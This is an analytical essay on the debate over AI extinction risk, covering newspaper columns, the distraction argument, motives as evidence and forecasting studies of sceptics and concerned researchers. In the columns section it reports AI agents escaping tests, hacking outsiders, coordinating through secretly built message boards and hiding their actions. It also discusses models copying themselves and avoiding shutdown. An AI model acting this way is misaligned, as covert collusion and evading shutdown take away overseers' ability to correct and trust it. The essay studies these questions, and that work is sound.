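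Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and keep copies of itself in many places. This follows fairly easily from their definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly outperforms people at almost everything, including persuasion and planning. The argument is less convincing against critics such as Barnett and colleagues, who expect a long stage of weaker systems first. The earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build a superintelligence, requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. The evidence here is more concrete, since a 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months and none of the leading ones did.

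Pinker and Alexander were still arguing in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker (2026) replied with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay that distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

### The distraction argument, *Nature* and Huw Price

In June 2023, the scientific journal *Nature* made the distraction argument in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, spurs countries to race, and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand.

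These causal claims are hard to establish. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could have caused both the investment and the worry. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This shows that a politician can attend to present harms while others talk of extinction, though not whether he would have done more without that talk.

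Even if all four effects are real, the argument also depends on its second premise, that the total amount of attention is fixed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines suggested that this isn't true of individuals, but it is closer to true of a parliament's timetable. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-off.

The conclusion is also weaker than the editorial's title. Talk of extinction could distract from present harms and still be justified, just as a fire alarm can be justified in interrupting a meeting. To conclude that people should stop talking about extinction, the editors needed the further premise that the danger is too unlikely to deserve the time.

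In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) addresses that missing premise. He proposes that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had argued for hours the day before that it was too cold to launch, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its own engineers put the real figure at about one in 100.

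Price suggests judging a danger to the whole species by a standard closer to that of commercial flying. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extraordinarily sure that it is negligible, and Price argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

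One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by describing a horrible enough outcome, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets a wallet by threatening something unimaginably bad. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That reply is enough to answer an editorial that wanted the subject dropped, but the estimates come largely from the experts whose judgement the critics question.

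The rule also justifies research better than it justifies a halt. Studying a danger costs little compared with the harm that might result. Halting AI could deprive the world of new medicines, and Cowen's claims about China and the lack of a safe alternative would then matter a great deal. Price asks only that people work on short-term and long-term risks together. He co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he has a professional interest in such research, but readers can check his arithmetic themselves.

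### Columns after the September 2026 resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted columns on both sides, three of them on 14 September. The science writer Philip Ball attacked the warnings twice, first in the British weekly The New World (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*) and again in October in the magazine Prospect (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). In the American news site The Intercept, Lennard (2026, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*) criticised the company heads who had joined in the warnings. On the worried side, Futrelle (2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*) told readers of The Nation to be afraid and to demand regulation.

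| Column | Reasons about AI | Reasons about people |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, The New World | The escaped OpenAI model had its usual safeguards switched off, and operators could have stopped it | Insiders are not gurus, and alarm can work as salesmanship |
| Ball, Prospect | The case for danger has not changed in years | The industry has taught the public to treat its members as geniuses |
| Lennard | AI already does harm, for instance through data centres and weapons | Talk of extinction is convenient for executives, and the timing is suspicious |
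| Futrelle | Agents from three companies escaped and hacked outsiders, and some tried to cover it up | Insiders sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone |

Ball objects in The New World that nobody asked how Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, arrived at a more than 10% chance of extinction. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the OpenAI incident. Ball quotes Melanie Mitchell, who says that incident happened because OpenAI lacked proper security. He concludes that the danger of extinction is a fantasy and that laws are urgently needed against fraud, deepfakes and abusive images.

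His premises support a more modest conclusion, that there is little public evidence behind the warnings. An unexplained 10% could be too low as well as too high. His best fact supports both sides. Ball writes that the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention", but that kind of inattention is part of the fourth step of the loss-of-control argument.

In Prospect, Ball writes that the real counterargument is about the framing, not the numbers. He describes how the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". His argument is a good reason for journalists to ask harder questions, and for readers not to assume that the people who build a system can foresee its effects on the world. But a story that suits an industry and flatters its engineers can still be true,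 so readers can't judge the size of the danger from the framing.

Lennard's argument is almost entirely about the executives who warn of extinction. She says they benefit if the public discusses extinction instead of known harms, and that their warnings conveniently drew attention away from data centres and AI in classrooms just as opposition to both was growing. Lennard is careful not to rely on what the executives believe, so evidence that they are sincere would not weaken the argument. But the argument would also apply equally well if AI were about to kill everyone. The timing has another explanation, since the companies had just disclosed that their own models had broken out of tests. The remaining claim, that talk of extinction distracts from known harms, depends on the same premise about limited attention.

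Futrelle gives the most evidence about AI. He lists hacks by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, then reports what outside investigators found about the OpenAI hack. About 1,200 agents had used message boards they secretly built to plan the attack together and hide it afterwards. Schmidt had asked whether people wouldn't notice. OpenAI did notice, but the public learned the full scale only about a month after the first report.

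Futrelle compares the incidents to cockroaches, since seeing one usually means many more are hiding. That inference is sound for cockroaches because they breed out of sight, but a run of AI disclosures might instead mean that companies had started checking their records. His better evidence is that outsiders found hacks the company had not reported, although OpenAI called the agents' actions in one of these cases "benign".

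The larger gap in Futrelle's argument is between hacking and extinction, where Futrelle relies on insiders' feelings. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Cotra knew the case in detail, so her view is worth more than a stranger's, but a takeover could still be very unlikely even if we were more than halfway there. Futrelle also stresses that Hubinger spoke "with utter sincerity", but that is evidence of what Hubinger believes rather than of the risk itself.

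Ball's and Futrelle's columns together raise the question of whether agents like these would have been as persistent and secretive with the safeguards on, but neither answers it. If they would have been, Mitchell's explanation is much less reassuring; otherwise, the incident can mostly be blamed on careless engineers.

### When a motive counts as evidence

Motives matter when readers have to take someone's word, but not when they can check the reasons themselves, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on who pays the person making it. Price similarly advises institutions to ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on how credible the advice is.

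A financial motive for warning of extinction makes the warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose an executive would warn of extinction 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because such warnings attract investors. Hearing the warning multiplies the odds of real danger by 80/60, or about 1.3. If a scientist with nothing to sell would give the same warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, hearing it multiplies the odds by four. A strong enough motive can make a warning no evidence at all, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

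Columnists often miss that people's motives for warning about AI don't show whether the warning is true. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, argues that insiders who predict the end of humanity are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. If that is true of all of them, readers should ignore the insiders and look for other evidence, but they would be no closer to knowing that AI is safe.

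People can test whether the motive explains the warnings by checking whether those who lack it give the same warnings. Alexander (2026) does this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He found that Dario Amodei had discussed the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and years before Anthropic existed. Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", both risked large sums in company shares by leaving.

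This is good evidence that the fear is genuine, which Ball had already granted. Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", because an executive can sincerely fear AI and also favour rules that happen to burden smaller competitors. He also writes that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

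People who call the danger exaggerated deserve the same scrutiny. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *Roundup #88* (Smith, 2026) lists investors and the Trump administration, which fears for economic growth, among the main opponents of an AI slowdown. Since both sides include people with a financial interest, that interest alone can't show which side is wrong.

### Signs that a columnist understands the subject

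A good sign of understanding is that the writer can point to the exact inference that fails. Alexander reduced part of Cowen's essay to two lines and tried three ways of repairing the argument before rejecting it, so readers could see what he denied and say exactly where they disagreed. Futrelle's headline is less precise, because "AI risk deniers" covers both people who doubt any of the five steps and people who merely put present harms first.

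Another is that the writer includes facts that don't help their argument. Lennard suspects that talk of doom attracts investment, but mentions that AI shares had fallen in the days after the warnings. Jacobin, by contrast, told its readers in a caption that such talk "hasn't hurt business".

Writers who know a subject also tend to explain how an incident happened. Ball's account of the disabled safeguards and Futrelle's account of the message boards give readers details to reason from, which the phrase "AI goes rogue" does not.

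It also helps to separate what a witness saw from what the witness predicts, as Marcus (2026) does in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, considers extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy, but he defended Coxon against false claims about his career and politics. Marcus thinks Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but had no special knowledge of whether humanity will survive.

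The columnists rarely say what would change their minds. Cowen came closest by asking for a model, though it is hard to tell from his essay which model he could accept. Ball could have named an incident that would worry him, such as agents escaping with every safeguard on while their operators are watching. Futrelle could have said how many months without a new escape would let him relax.

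## Forecasters who studied each other's arguments for weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies prediction, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks looking for evidence that would change their minds. They read, argued, summarised each other's positions and estimated how particular events before 2030 would change their opinions. Opponents do not seem to have engaged with each other so thoroughly in any other study of AI risk, yet the two sides' final estimates of the danger differed by a factor of more than 100.

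### A tournament that changed few minds

The institute had tried something similar the year before. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in prediction tournaments) estimated the chances of disasters, including nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process that gave participants incentives to argue persuasively as well as to predict accurately.

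At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

Some readers blamed the tournament for the lack of agreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months spent partly on other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant said that discussion had dwindled, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Like Field's suggestion about sceptical researchers, these explanations imply that people would agree more if they knew the arguments better. The institute designed its 2023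 study partly to test whether this was true.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart forecasters and AI researchers usually are.

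The sceptics read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent set of readings and sessions on the case for scepticism. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The study was therefore a better test of whether arguments for concern would persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments would persuade the concerned group.

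Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. In a survey at the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side, which is close to Caplan's test of whether people can pass for their opponents. A sceptic with the alias Blake answered in the voice of the concerned side, writing that "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the sceptics had given no convincing reason to stop worrying about instrumental convergence.

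Most of the summaries matched what the other side had said. Sceptics could explain the arguments that alignment is hard, progress has been fast and competition discourages caution. Concerned participants could explain the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is difficult and the case for worry is mostly theoretical. But the sceptics had also argued that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous AI, and that there is little reason to think AI would want to harm people. Neither point appears in the researchers' list of what the concerned group attributed to the sceptics, though a few individual answers came close. People had only three choices each, so they had to leave something out, but these two points turned out to be central to the dispute.

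The researchers, not the opponents, decided whether the summaries matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The exercise is still much better evidence of understanding than a poll. It shows that both groups knew the main arguments, but not that everyone could apply them to an unfamiliar case.

### What the discussion changed

The table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

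| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, or a fifth, but persuasion explains little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting someone who corrected a typing error.

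The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI would not count, although it is usually considered an existential risk. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* thought that extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The study's percentages are therefore not comparable with most p(doom) figures.

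A broader definition would not have removed the disagreement, though. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptical group's was 1%.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For the event in each question, participants gave the probability that it would happen, nearly always by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of the event happening or not, must average to the person's current estimate.

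A useful crux has to be both important and reasonably likely. If an event would terrify everyone but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, people will probably learn nothing from it.

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

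| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

If testers find the abilities, Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 points, and if they don't, it falls by 3.5. The expected size of the change is:

0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 ≈ 4.8 percentage points

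The two halves of this sum are equal, so the expected rise cancels the expected fall. This must hold for anyone whose estimates are consistent, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried already. For Blake, the expected size of the change is 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.004, or about 0.006 points, so Blake expects to learn almost nothing from the answer, while Yael expects to learn a good deal.

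The same figures show how far apart the two would be afterwards. They now differ by 22.7 points. They would differ by about 30.3 if testers found the abilities and by 19.2 if they didn't. To combine these, the researchers used a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, 22.2%, which they got by taking the geometric mean of the odds:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

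So the best shared crux narrows the gap by about one point. The researchers report a slightly larger reduction, 5.35% of the disagreement or about 1.2 points, because they used a logarithmic scale, which gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than a move from 15% to 18%.

Even this small convergence depends on the compromise, which gives some weight to Blake's belief that testers will probably find nothing. Yael would worry less if they found nothing, which would narrow the gap, while alarming evidence would widen it. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points.

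The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that testers would find the abilities. Some concerned participants said the discovery would partly reassure them, since it would mean the tests worked. The break-outs of summer 2026 are relevant, but the answer is yes only if testers conclude that models have all three abilities.

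For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe. That would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only because of strong new evidence, though the pattern looks like deference.

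All these estimates are unstable. One question was about the risk of catastrophe if, by 2030, there had been two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when they answered in ten minutes and 17% when they spent about an hour. Individual answers after the longer period ranged from 6% or lower to 90% or higher. People may not know how they would react to events they have never experienced.

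### The next few years and the next thousand

Some of the disagreement was about the near future, but the groups agreed on more than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. The table gives their median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a coding milestone by 2030 | 70% | 65% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems by 2030 | 20% | 10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
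| The US requires testing of AI before deployment by 2030 | 10% | 80% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI exceeds human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics expected slightly more of AI in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. In the near term, the groups disagreed about whether AI would show dangerous behaviour and how governments would respond. Even these disagreements explained little of the gap between the groups, as no single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of it. The researchers did not ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might matter more.

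Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most mental work this century. The sceptics doubted that it would then take over quickly. They expected many important tasks to still need humans, robots to lag behind software, and society to deliberately hold back some systems. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

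The sceptics also spread the danger over a much longer period. Severe harm in the last row includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such outcomes before 2100 at 7.6% and the concerned group put it at 35%, but their totals for a thousand years were close. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high. "Sceptic" is a misleading name for some of them, who were quite worried about AI but not about extinction by 2100.

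Of the claims in the five-step argument, the sceptics largely accepted that companies would build very capable AI. They doubted that it would develop dangerous goals, that society would fail to respond, and that even a hostile AI could kill everyone.

These doubts reflected a more general difference in outlook. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that something would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would do well alongside something much cleverer, given that so many large animals had died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted.

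A concerned participant called Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Sceptics list what has to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities. Teshi and others in the concerned group list what has to go right for it to survive. With five conditions at 50% each, the first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second about a 3% chance of survival. Both calculations are correct, but the two groups disagree about which outcome to expect if nothing special happens, and answering the questions about 2030 would not settle that.

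### Why understanding need not bring agreement

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share the same starting probabilities, and who all know each other's current estimates, can't keep disagreeing. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that assuming identical starting points is a problem in practice. Suppose two people agree that some discovery is four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as it is if AI won't. Someone who started at 20% should move to 50%, while someone who started at 0.1% should move to about 0.4%. They are now further apart in percentage points, even though they understood the evidence in the same way.

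Rosenberg and colleagues also allow for less rational explanations, such as loyalty to a social group, which the study can't distinguish from honest differences in starting point. But the study makes it hard to argue that people who reject the case for worry have never heard it, or that people who accept it have never met an intelligent sceptic. Yael and Blake both knew the arguments and could quantify what would change their minds. They can't both be right about the size of the risk, and their understanding doesn't show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

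Opponents who collaborate on other subjects also often fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars' answers reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% amounted to "it's complicated". Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is progress even if neither side gives up its theory. The AI study was later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

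### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the questions from the 2023 study run until 2030, so nobody can yet say which of the 22 participants understood the near future best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall.

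Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to a group of AI results that came about, and experts gave 24.6%. Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, but a series of misses in the same direction suggests a shared mistake.

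Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had done better but had still expected too little. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to favour this conclusion, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

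One group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which people forecast scores on several AI tests for the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most of the other tests, but underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. They were forecasting at most about a year ahead, which is much easier than predicting in 2022 what AI would do in 2025.

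Superforecasters have since revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected AGI later than the experts did, now expect it slightly earlier. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by more than the experts had, while the public's expectations had hardly changed.

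Even these revised forecasts soon looked cautious. Panellists estimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. The medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

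Similarly, in an earlier round of the same panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

Knowing about AI seems to have helped, since experts were more accurate than superforecasters on the AI questions in 2022. But it probably helped because experts knew how fast AI was improving, which a person can know without understanding why a system might resist control. The company leaders also had the advantage of seeing models that nobody outside had tested.

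### From speed to catastrophe

If the sceptics in the 2023 study were wrong about the speed of AI, it mostly doesn't follow that they were also wrong about its dangers. They already gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, someone who holds both sceptical medians must think that powerful AI has about a 0.12% ÷ 0.9 = 0.13% chance of leading to one. Making powerful AI certain would therefore raise that person's estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%, because nearly all of their optimism comes from doubting that powerful AI would lead to catastrophe.

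The speed of AI progress matters more to sceptics who expected the danger to be a long way off. One of them, James, said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because he thought dangerous AI would take a long time to build and even longer to kill everyone. If the developments he expected after 2100 arrive decades early, he should raise his estimate for this century.

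But the 22 participants didn't all see fast progress as bad news. Ten said that if AI or anything else made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, they would consider a catastrophe more likely. Eight said they would consider it less likely, and four said their view wouldn't change. Both groups were divided on this. Some participants thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable systems, and others thought it would mean that systems capable enough to be dangerous had arrived.

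A better record on AI progress is a reason to give the experts' views on AI more weight, and the Olympiad result offers one way to estimate how much more. Experts gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now, on that evidence alone, trust the experts about 3.7 times as much. Applying the same weights to the 2022 median forecasts of extinction, 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, raises the combined estimate from 1.7% to 2.4%. Ignoring the superforecasters altogether would raise it only to 3%, far below the concerned group's 20%.

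Even that adjustment assumes that skill at predicting a mathematics contest carries over to predicting human extinction. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that were settled within two years. The experts and superforecasters could check their Olympiad forecasts after three years, but their extinction forecasts run until 2100.
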